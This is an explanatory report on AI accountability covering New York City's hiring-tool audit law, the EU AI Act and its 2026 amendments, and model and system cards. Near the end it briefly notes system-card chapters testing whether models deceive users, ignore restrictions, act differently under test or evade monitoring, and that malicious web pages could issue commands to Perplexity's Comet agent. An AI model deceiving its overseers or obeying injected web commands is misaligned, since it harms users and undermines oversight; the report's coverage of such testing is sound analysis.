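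When an employer has too little data of its own, the auditor may use test data, and DCWP sets no requirements for those data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used a random-number function to generate applicants' scores, so the results have no bearing on how the tool treats people. Some reports from different employers contained many identical results, possibly because the employers' data were pooled, but a reader could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. The law requires employers to publish the date they began using the tool, but the researchers could not find this date for 86% of the audits.

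One auditor gave "passed" verdicts even when the sex or race of most applicants was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which that firm failed anyone.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The Office of the New York State Comptroller, which audits public bodies in the state, examined DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and published its findings in December 2025. The fullest account is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits under the law and so would gain from stricter enforcement.

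DCWP reviewed 32 companies and, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff then reviewed the same companies and identified 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditors' independence, data and methods, and public posting. Nobody has proved these violations, and a company may account for several.

The 32 companies were on lists that Cornell and the ACLU had compiled of employers with published audits, so they had made the most visible effort to comply. The review could not show how many employers had wrongly decided that the law did not apply to them. It therefore did not resolve the problem of null compliance, even though the Comptroller's staff could question the agency and read its files.

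Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that DCWP relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools. Rejected applicants, like Rotterdam's welfare recipients, may not know that software scored them. When the Comptroller's staff posed as complainants and called 311, the city's helpline, most of their calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Wright and colleagues had written that DCWP lacked the power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller's office concluded that DCWP had this power and rarely used it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the office as calling enforcement "ineffective".

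DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. The first point is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints and receives two would see no such evidence even if violations were widespread.

### What the city has changed

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to give clearer instructions for complaints, improve tracking, check each year whether employers had renewed their audits, and get help from the city's technology office in reviewing the audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. These refusals matter more than the promises because better handling of complaints will achieve little if almost nobody complains.

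Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the agency's commissioner in early 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early focus that includes algorithmic decisions, pricing and subscriptions. The firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. When the city council held a hearing on AI in October, Levine was emphasizing enforcement of existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

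In May 2026, a council member introduced a bill to create a separate AI office that would run an online complaint portal, inform the public and recommend enforcement. In August 2026, the city's page on the law, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still said that enforcement "will begin" on July 5, 2023.

These changes could lead to more investigations, but they don't alter the definition that lets employers decide whether they need an audit. As of their 2025 study, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

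### Whether to widen, replace or drop the law

Employers and their lawyers mostly want a narrow law. Goldberg Segalla's *As Artificial Intelligence Becomes More Self Regulated on Federal Level* interprets it as covering only employers that rely primarily on the tools rather than on human judgment. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, stresses that differing state and local rules make compliance complex for employers. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some New York employers have avoided the tools altogether, even without enforcement. Whether avoiding the tools helps applicants depends on how fair the human recruiters are, and no law requires employers to publish figures on them.

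Auditors tend to want better rules, and they would also get more business from more audits. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), written by staff of the audit firm Eticas, describes the law's tests as a minimum and reports problems with the data, the demographic groups and the metrics. Other auditors told researchers that they struggled to get the data they needed and feared that dishonest clients would pick favorable samples.

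Civil-rights and consumer groups want a broader law with stronger enforcement. Consumer Reports' *New Research* criticizes how much freedom companies have to decide whether the law covers them. Gerchick and colleagues propose a public archive of all audits, tests for disability and age, better access for auditors, and results at the cutoffs employers actually use. They would also require employers to register an audit before using a tool. They doubt that even all ten of their proposals would be enough.

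A register would not by itself end null compliance, because a company that believes it is exempt would not register. The city could instead require every employer that uses software to score or rank applicants to file a short statement, including its reasons if it claims an exemption. DCWP could then check a sample of those claims. Filing would take an honest employer little effort, and the city would know for the first time roughly how many employers use such tools. Laws for frontier AI developers usually use computing power and revenue to define who is covered, which leaves companies less room to decide for themselves that they are exempt.

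New York State legislators tried to extend the city's audit requirement but failed, according to Goldberg Segalla. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* (2024) describes two bills that would have required yearly audit reports and notices for a broad range of products, including résumé screeners. Since January 2026, Illinois' human rights act has instead banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of AI use. A ban addresses the harm directly, but to prove discrimination, a rejected applicant still needs the kind of figures an audit would provide.

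The argument for repealing Local Law 144 is that employers pay for audits few applicants can find, and that a weak audit may reassure people about an unfair tool. Employers have little need to campaign for repeal while they can decide the law doesn't apply to them. But repeal would remove companies' main reason to publish any figures. Researchers found the random test scores and the missing data only because some employers had published their audits.

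## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers hiring software, as New York City's law does, but it applies in 27 countries and also covers software for lending, welfare, schools, policing and medical devices. The act entered into force in August 2024. It binds companies directly, including foreign ones that sell their systems in the EU or whose systems produce output used there.

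The act bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and places almost no requirements on most software. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product with its own EU safety law, such as a medical device or an elevator (Annex I), or because its use is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples of such uses.

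The act places most duties on either the provider or the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organization that uses it. Both definitions are in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. Those for Annex III uses were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but a few days earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027.

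### A hiring tool, article by article

Suppose a vendor in Milan sells a program that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. Two customers buy it, a private parcel company and a city government.

The vendor first has to decide whether its product is high-risk. Article 6 exempts programs that have a listed use but do only minor work, such as converting CVs to a common format. A program that ranks people can't qualify, because the exemption never covers profiling. A vendor that claims the exemption must write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. In New York, by contrast, an employer that considers itself exempt leaves no record. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept the EU register but deleted the field in which vendors summarized their grounds. Authorities can still ask for the full reasoning.

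Article 9, on risk management, requires the vendor to identify foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The vendor must repeat this throughout the tool's life. It must also test the tool before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", as quoted by DATUREX, a German data protection firm.

Suppose the vendor decides in January that the top fifth of the tool's ranking must include at least 85% of the applicants whom good recruiters would shortlist, and that the rates for women and men may differ by at most five percentage points. In May, the top fifth includes 90% of the suitable men and 82% of the suitable women. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 86%, which meets the first threshold, but the eight-point gap exceeds the limit. The vendor can't quietly raise the limit to ten,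 because the January record shows five. It could, however, have set the limit at ten in January, since the act requires only that thresholds be appropriate to the tool's purpose.

The vendor needs to know applicants' ethnicity to find a gap between ethnic groups, and EU data protection law gives such data special protection. The act permits providers to use it to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, is not enough, but they must delete it afterwards. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers, so the parcel company could run its own test, though it has no duty to. New York's auditors often had no data on applicants' ethnicity.

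**Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV).** The vendor must write a technical file before the tool goes on sale and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the contents, which include:

- the intended purpose and the version
- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
- what the system is "designed to optimise for"
- where the data came from, and how the developers selected and labeled them
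- accuracy overall and for specific groups
- foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk
- test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons"

Annex IV's item on optimization may be the most useful. A hiring tool that predicts whom recruiters shortlisted in the past will repeat their prejudices, while one that predicts who did well in the job might not. Epic's use of billing codes to identify sepsis would have belonged under this item. Unlike NIST's framework, Annex IV has no item for documenting risks that nobody measured.

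Smaller vendors can fill in a simplified form instead, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page. The Omnibus extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 employees, so many sellers of hiring software will probably qualify. The Commission still has to design the form, which will determine how much this option matters.

**Logs (Article 12).** The European Commission's *Article 12* text requires that the tool be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the purposes of the logs, which do not include reconstructing one person's case: identifying risks and substantial changes, helping the provider monitor the tool after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation.

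Suppose an applicant to the parcel company ranks 41st out of 300, and the company interviews the top 20. To reproduce that rank, an investigator needs the scores of the other 299 applicants too, because the rank depends on them. A log of times, versions and errors might satisfy Article 12 without containing any scores. The act also requires companies to keep logs for only six months, unless the tool's purpose or another law requires longer, so the company may have deleted them by the time an applicant complains in the eighth month.

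*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that typical logs are insufficient for high-risk work shared by people and software. Many serious failures happen because people are confused about who is responsible or because nobody exercised oversight, and a record of inputs and outputs doesn't show these causes. The parcel company's log could show a rank of 41 and a rejection without showing whether a recruiter opened the CV.

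Article 14, on human oversight, requires the vendor to design the tool so that people can understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, and override or stop it. The employer must assign competent people with the authority to do this. However, a recruiter with four hours to review 300 applications has 48 seconds for each, which makes an override button of little use. Counting overrides, as US supervisors told banks to do in 2011, would at least show whether recruiters ever disagree with the ranking.

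Article 27 requires the city to carry out a **fundamental rights impact assessment** before it first uses the tool. The parcel company does not have to do one. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone using AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The city must describe how it will use the tool and how often, which groups it may affect, the specific risks to them, the human oversight, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

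The city sends the results to a national regulator, but it doesn't need permission to proceed, and Article 27 doesn't require it to consult applicants. It may also rely on an assessment the vendor has already made. Amsterdam carried out similar assessments for its welfare model and still ran the pilot, which its own Participation Council had opposed. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a law journal article, argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum and that national authorities may examine public uses more rigorously. Countries have much less room to add to providers' duties, because the act harmonizes those fully.

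### What a rejected applicant may learn

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer has to explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The person therefore asks the deployer, which may know little about how the vendor's model works.

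It isn't clear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An employer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then, while a job applicant could reply that Annex III already lists the systems covered.

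The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people subject to automated decisions a related right to request "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interpreted this phrase on February 27, 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment indicated poor credit. An Austrian court found the credit firm had explained too little. The Vienna authority responsible for enforcing that ruling then decided the firm had done enough, although the firm had provided no further information, and the customer went back to court.

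The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to say to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

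For the applicant in 41st place, such an explanation might be that three years of warehouse experience instead of one would have moved them up to 18th and secured an interview. This is more useful than a ranked list of factors like those in US credit notices, because the applicant learns what would have changed the outcome. But the company chooses which changes to report, so it could mention experience and omit that a different postal code would have had the same effect.

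The Court also ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides what the applicant may see. Someone outside the company therefore sees the information even if the applicant never does. National law can't rule out access in advance for all such cases.

The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score counts as such a decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. The right probably would not cover an applicant whose recruiter reads all 300 CVs and treats the ranking as one factor among several. Article 86 of the AI Act does not require the process to be fully automated, so it could cover that applicant.

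*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that Article 86 explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. According to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical effect because it is overshadowed by the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems.

### Who assesses a high-risk system

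A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before sale. Many summaries of the act give the impression that an outside body carries it out. For most of the uses in Annex III, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system. Outside assessors are called notified bodies, which are organizations that a national authority has approved for the work. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out who does what:

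| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, welfare, critical infrastructure, courts, and non-biometric uses in policing and migration | The provider |
| Biometrics (remote identification, categorization, emotion recognition), if the provider has fully applied harmonized standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics without such standards | A notified body |
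| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law specifies |

When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a public regulator replaces the notified body. The Omnibus confirms that biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that involve outside bodies.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the steps for a provider that assesses its own tool. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical file to judge whether the tool meets the requirements, and verifies that its development process and monitoring plan match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. The CE mark on a hiring tool therefore means that the vendor itself has judged the tool compliant.

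Rotterdam's welfare model would not have needed an outside assessor either. Accenture helped develop it, but if the city had put it into service under its own name, the city would have been both provider and deployer. It would have written the technical documentation, assessed the model and completed the fundamental rights assessment itself.

A notified body gets far more access than New York's auditors usually do. It can examine the training and test data, demand further tests or run its own, and inspect the trained model if its other checks are not enough. The provider still chooses and pays the notified body, much as an employer in New York chooses and pays its auditor.

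There are good reasons to let providers assess their own systems. They know the systems best, and Europe does not have enough qualified assessors for every hiring tool and exam grader. A provider that breaks the rules also risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, but only if a regulator investigates. New York's experience suggests that regulators who wait for complaints may open very few investigations. The Commission can require outside assessment for more uses without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

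Completing the harmonized standards would reduce outside assessment of biometric systems. Once the rules apply, a company that sells emotion recognition software must have a notified body assess it if the standards don't yet cover the requirements. When the standards are complete, the company can follow them and assess the software itself.

Some product laws also let manufacturers avoid outside assessment by following standards. A manufacturer that adds a high-risk AI component keeps this option as long as it also follows standards or official specifications covering all the AI requirements. The Parliament and Council wrote this rule into Article 43 in 2026.

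### Who can read the technical file

Vendors write the technical file for national authorities and notified bodies. Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the act, can demand the whole file, the training data and, under stricter conditions, the source code. They must keep trade secrets confidential.

Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents they need for their work. The original act let them request these documents directly. Since the Omnibus, they have to ask the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay and can get missing documents from the company. They keep any direct powers they have under other laws. The new route could help a small equality body that a large vendor would otherwise ignore, but it makes the body's investigation depend on the market surveillance authority's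 priorities.

The parcel company receives instructions for use that cover the tool's purpose, accuracy and known risks, but it doesn't receive the file. Applicants, journalists and researchers can read only the entry in the EU database, which for a public body also includes a summary of its fundamental rights assessment. The vendor has to measure the tool's accuracy for different groups but doesn't have to publish the results, so on this point New York's weak law gives applicants more information than the AI Act does.

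### General-purpose models

The act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini. They have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Under Article 53, developers must:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) and for national authorities
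- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, the documentation begins with the model's intended tasks, and its level of detail may vary with the model's size and risk. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

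Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk, meaning possible large-scale harm from the most capable models. The act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must evaluate the model, which includes trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Article 55 doesn't require anyone outside the company to take part in the evaluation.

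That demand appears only in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. In its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests, and to give those evaluators enough access, information and time.

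The code lets a developer do without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The second is when it fails to find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Both exceptions seem reasonable, since testing every small update would waste the time of scarce experts. But the developer itself judges whether its model is similarly safe, and it also sets the terms it offers evaluators.

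Signatories to the code send the AI Office a report on each model. The report must include any available external evaluations, as far as confidentiality allows, or a justification for having none. The public gets a summary at most, with sensitive material removed. The code also asks developers to give some independent researchers free access after release, and not to retaliate against them for publishing their findings, provided the researchers follow certain rules.

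By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Articles 53 and 55 still bind Meta, but it has not committed to using external evaluators. Developers that sign can rely on the code to show how they comply, but it does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonized standard would.

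The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and the Commission can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must give them access. The act provides no other way for a general-purpose model to be evaluated by someone the developer did not choose.

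The AI Office has had these powers for four months, so there is little evidence of how it uses them. Outsiders may also miss its first steps, because it can begin with a confidential request for documents.

The Omnibus extended the AI Office's supervision to most AI systems whose maker, or a company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model inside them. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the office would supervise OpenAI as the tool's provider, but a national authority would supervise the Milan vendor if it built its tool on the same model. For the systems it supervises, the office can inspect premises, order companies to keep documents, and appoint outside auditors. It must publish its decisions on violations and on the commitments it accepts from companies, which should eventually produce a better public record than New York's.

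### The delay and the missing standards

The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text of the Omnibus on June 16, and the Council, which represents the national governments, followed on June 29. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives July 24 as the date of publication, with entry into force three days later. The timetable is now as follows:

| Date | What applies |
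|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Definitions and the first eight bans |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement for general-purpose models |
| December 2, 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties for older general-purpose models |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, 16 months late |
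| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products, 12 months late |
| August 2, 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

The Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the delay. Many countries had not set up their authorities on time, and the harmonized standards were not ready. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later extended to August 2025. The standards bodies missed both deadlines.

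The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The others, including those on risk management and logging, were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

The case for delay is that companies would otherwise have had to guess what the law required. A vendor that spent heavily on its own method for measuring bias might have had to start again when the standard appeared. Small vendors would have suffered most, because they can't afford to do the work twice.

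Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act is overregulation and demands too much of high-risk systems. She wants more than a delay, and considers the Omnibus changes more cosmetic than real because they only give Brussels more time. She is right that most of the obligations remain. The Milan vendor will face nearly the same duties in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026, though perhaps with a shorter form to fill in.

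The act never made standards a condition of compliance, which is an argument for starting the checks sooner. Under Annex IV, a provider that has not applied any standards describes the solutions it used instead. The missing authorities are a better reason for delay, because self-assessment means little when nobody can demand the file. Even so, the EU could have postponed the assessments and fines while requiring vendors to start writing their records on time. Vendors need to set their thresholds before they see the results, even if regulators don't examine the records until later.

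The 16-month delay also increases the number of systems that are exempt indefinitely. The high-risk rules don't cover systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the Omnibus, one unit on the market before then is enough to exempt later units of the same model. If the Milan vendor sells its tool to a single customer in November 2027, it can go on selling the same model for years without a technical file or a conformity assessment.

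Many vendors will lose the exemption because they redesign their software often. But the rule rewards vendors that keep an old design, even when a new one would be fairer. The city's version of the tool would have to comply by August 2030, because the vendor intended it for a public authority. The parcel company could still be ranking applicants with the unchanged 2027 model in 2035, and under the wording of the exemption, those applicants might not have the right to an explanation.

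## Model cards and system cards

The technical file that the AI Act requires goes to regulators and assessors, and the public sees almost none of it. Outsiders learn most of what they know about an AI model from documents its developer publishes. A model card describes a model's uses, tests and limits, and a system card covers the whole product, including its safeguards. US state laws now require the largest developers to publish some of this information, but model cards began as a voluntary format for much simpler models.

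### From datasheets to model cards

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that dataset creators record why they made the data, what it contains, how they collected it and what uses it suits. The proposal follows a practice in electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses.

Later that year, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a matching document for trained models. Companies had sold face recognition and other software that worked badly for some groups, and the errors came to light only when the people affected reported them. A model card would be one or two pages long and have nine fields:

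- **Model details:** the developer, date, version, type of model and license
- **Intended use:** the main uses and users, and the uses that are out of scope
- **Factors:** the groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect how well the model works
- **Metrics:** the measures of performance, any decision thresholds, and the reasons for choosing them
- **Evaluation data:** the datasets behind the test results, and why the developer chose them
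- **Training data:** the same information, as far as the developer can give it
- **Quantitative analyses:** the results for each factor and for combinations of factors
- **Ethical considerations:** sensitive data, possible harms and steps to reduce them
- **Caveats and recommendations:** groups missing from the tests, and further tests the model needs

The main purpose of model cards was to report results by group. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. Among people the program labeled as smiling, the share who were not smiling was much higher for older men than for other groups, a difference that an overall error rate would have hidden.

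The format had two weaknesses from the start. Companies could keep their training data secret. A second sample card, for software that detects toxic comments, listed its training data as "proprietary". Mitchell and colleagues also conceded that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of the people who write it. They thought it unlikely that anyone could standardize cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and suggested outside audits as an additional tool.

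Many developers adopted model cards on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site that offers a guidebook and a web form for writing them. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 of these cards, reports that they had a moderate effect on downloads. Developers who wanted more users therefore had a modest incentive to write them.

The short format still suits tools with a single purpose. In November 2026, OpenAI released software that identifies images of child sexual abuse, along with a card containing its test results. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, including Mitchell, welcomed the card in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (2026) because platforms had relied on a few such tools whose makers disclosed very little. Possessing the images is a crime in most countries, so outsiders can hardly test these tools, and a developer's figures may be the only ones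 a platform can get.

### A system card from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) covers one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. Because the safeguards differ, readers could not learn what each product will do from a card that covered the model alone.

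OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra two days later. The first nine chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) end on about page 70, and a chapter on dangerous capabilities follows. OpenAI divided the space roughly as follows:

| Subject | Pages |
|---|---|
| Safety overview | 2 |
| Training data and methods | 1 |
| OpenAI's own use of the model | under 1 |
| Harmful requests and images | 6 |
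| Attempts to get around the safeguards or hijack the model | 4 |
| Health answers | 2 |
| False statements | 1 |
| Alignment: whether the model deceives users, ignores restrictions or behaves differently under test | 23 |
| Monitorability: whether monitoring can catch misbehavior | 28 |

The card covers test results more fully than anything else on the 2018 list. Training data has its own field in a model card, but here it shares about a page with training methods. These nine chapters have no headings for intended use, ethical considerations or caveats, though OpenAI may cover them under other headings. Only one heading names a group of people, users under 18. Mitchell and colleagues mostly asked whether a model worked equally well for everyone, while OpenAI gives most of its space to whether the model can be trusted and supervised.

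The original format has no counterpart to the chapters on alignment and monitorability, or to the sections on outside tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the safety lab Apollo Research. The sections on outside tests take up roughly three of the 70 pages.

*Behold Mythos!*, a news article on the models that Anthropic released in June, describes their system card as lengthy but lists the parameter count (the number of values a model has learned), architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Readers of a two-page model card from 2018 would have expected it to state at least the type of model.

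Long cards are also hard to compare, even when the same company wrote them. OpenAI's September card covered dangerous capabilities in its tenth chapter. Eleven weeks later, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) covered them in its second, according to the section numbers in a blogger's review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out that different labs often run different tests, and that even on the same test they may use different versions, tools or settings. The number of attempts can matter a great deal. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, ten independent attempts will include at least one success 97% of the time, so two labs could report 30% and 97% for the same ability.

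Developers date their corrections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on June 9. Two days later, Anthropic added a list of changes, including fixes to charts that had the wrong model's name and to an incorrect setting for one result. OpenAI's November card also has a change log.

### How much developers disclose

Researchers from Stanford and other universities have measured disclosure since 2023 with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Foundation models are general-purpose models that other products build on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, from December 2025.

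The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 cover the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use. The researchers invite companies to submit a report, and write one themselves for important companies that don't submit one. Two researchers score each indicator separately, and in 2025 they agreed 89% of the time. Companies can then respond to their scores, which raised the 2025 average by almost ten points. One member of the team joined Google after the scores were final, and a colleague reviewed that member's contributions.

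| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The drop in 2025 is partly due to changes in the index. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the researchers made several others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), Midjourney (14) and xAI (14). Without these companies, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop.

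Some companies did become more secretive, however. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's summary page for the project, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. Much of the improvement in 2024 had come from such reports, in which companies published new information on about 17 indicators on average.

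The areas with the lowest average scores in 2025 were:

- the size, languages and subjects of the training data (15% of available points)
- how much people use the model, where and for what (25%)
- computing power and its environmental effects (26%)
- which products, companies and governments use the model (29%)
- where the training data came from (31%)
- risks (32%)

Twelve of the 13 companies published capability test results, which help sell a model, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Only IBM, which scored 95, published a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model solved the problems or had already seen the answers.

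The 2025 edition covers models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so the companies' newer cards might score differently.

Disclosure is worse for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, searched public documents on 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025:

| What the researchers found | Agents, out of 30 |
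|---|---|
| Results from capability tests | 9 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |

These figures cover only published information, so a company may have tested its agent without publishing anything. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four companies made substantive comments. HubSpot, which sells business software, reported that an outside firm had tested the security of its agents, but published neither the methods nor the results.

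Most of the agents run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, which may have a long system card. But that card can't cover how the model behaves once another company gives it tools, memory and access to a customer's accounts. Staufer and colleagues argue that the behaviors that matter most for safety come from this combination.

### Late and missing cards

Developers sometimes release a model before publishing its card, or without publishing one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and opened it to free users within days, but did not publish a model card until mid-April. Google said the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider the model a frontier model.

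Both explanations have some merit, since writing a full card for every experiment or minor model would take time away from the cards for important models. But a model's risk depends on what it can do and who can use it, and the word "experimental" describes only the company's plans. OpenAI's reason is better if its model adds no new risks, but readers would need test results to judge that. In both cases, the developer decided for itself whether the model needed a public card, much as New York employers decide whether their hiring software needs an audit.

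OpenAI was punctual with GPT-6.2, publishing the card on November 17, the day it released the model.

Other products have no card. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluations or outside testing for Comet, an agent built into Perplexity's web browser, although users have little chance to intervene once it starts a task. In 2025, security researchers showed that malicious web pages could issue commands to Comet. Perplexity had published research on defending against such attacks but had not reported how well Comet resisted them.

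One company that declined to submit a report for the Transparency Index told Wan and colleagues that it did not consider itself an AI developer. Another said its team was too busy. A third said that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

### Why developers hold back

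Wan and colleagues attribute much of the secrecy to incentives. A company that lists its training data may help authors and publishers sue it for copyright infringement, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Details of its computing power may help competitors. A published account of a model's risks could help an injured customer show that the company knew about them.

These explanations are plausible, but they don't all justify secrecy. The threat of a copyright suit explains why a company would hide its sources, but the people whose work it used have a strong claim to know. Competition is a better reason to withhold details of a training method than to withhold safety test results.

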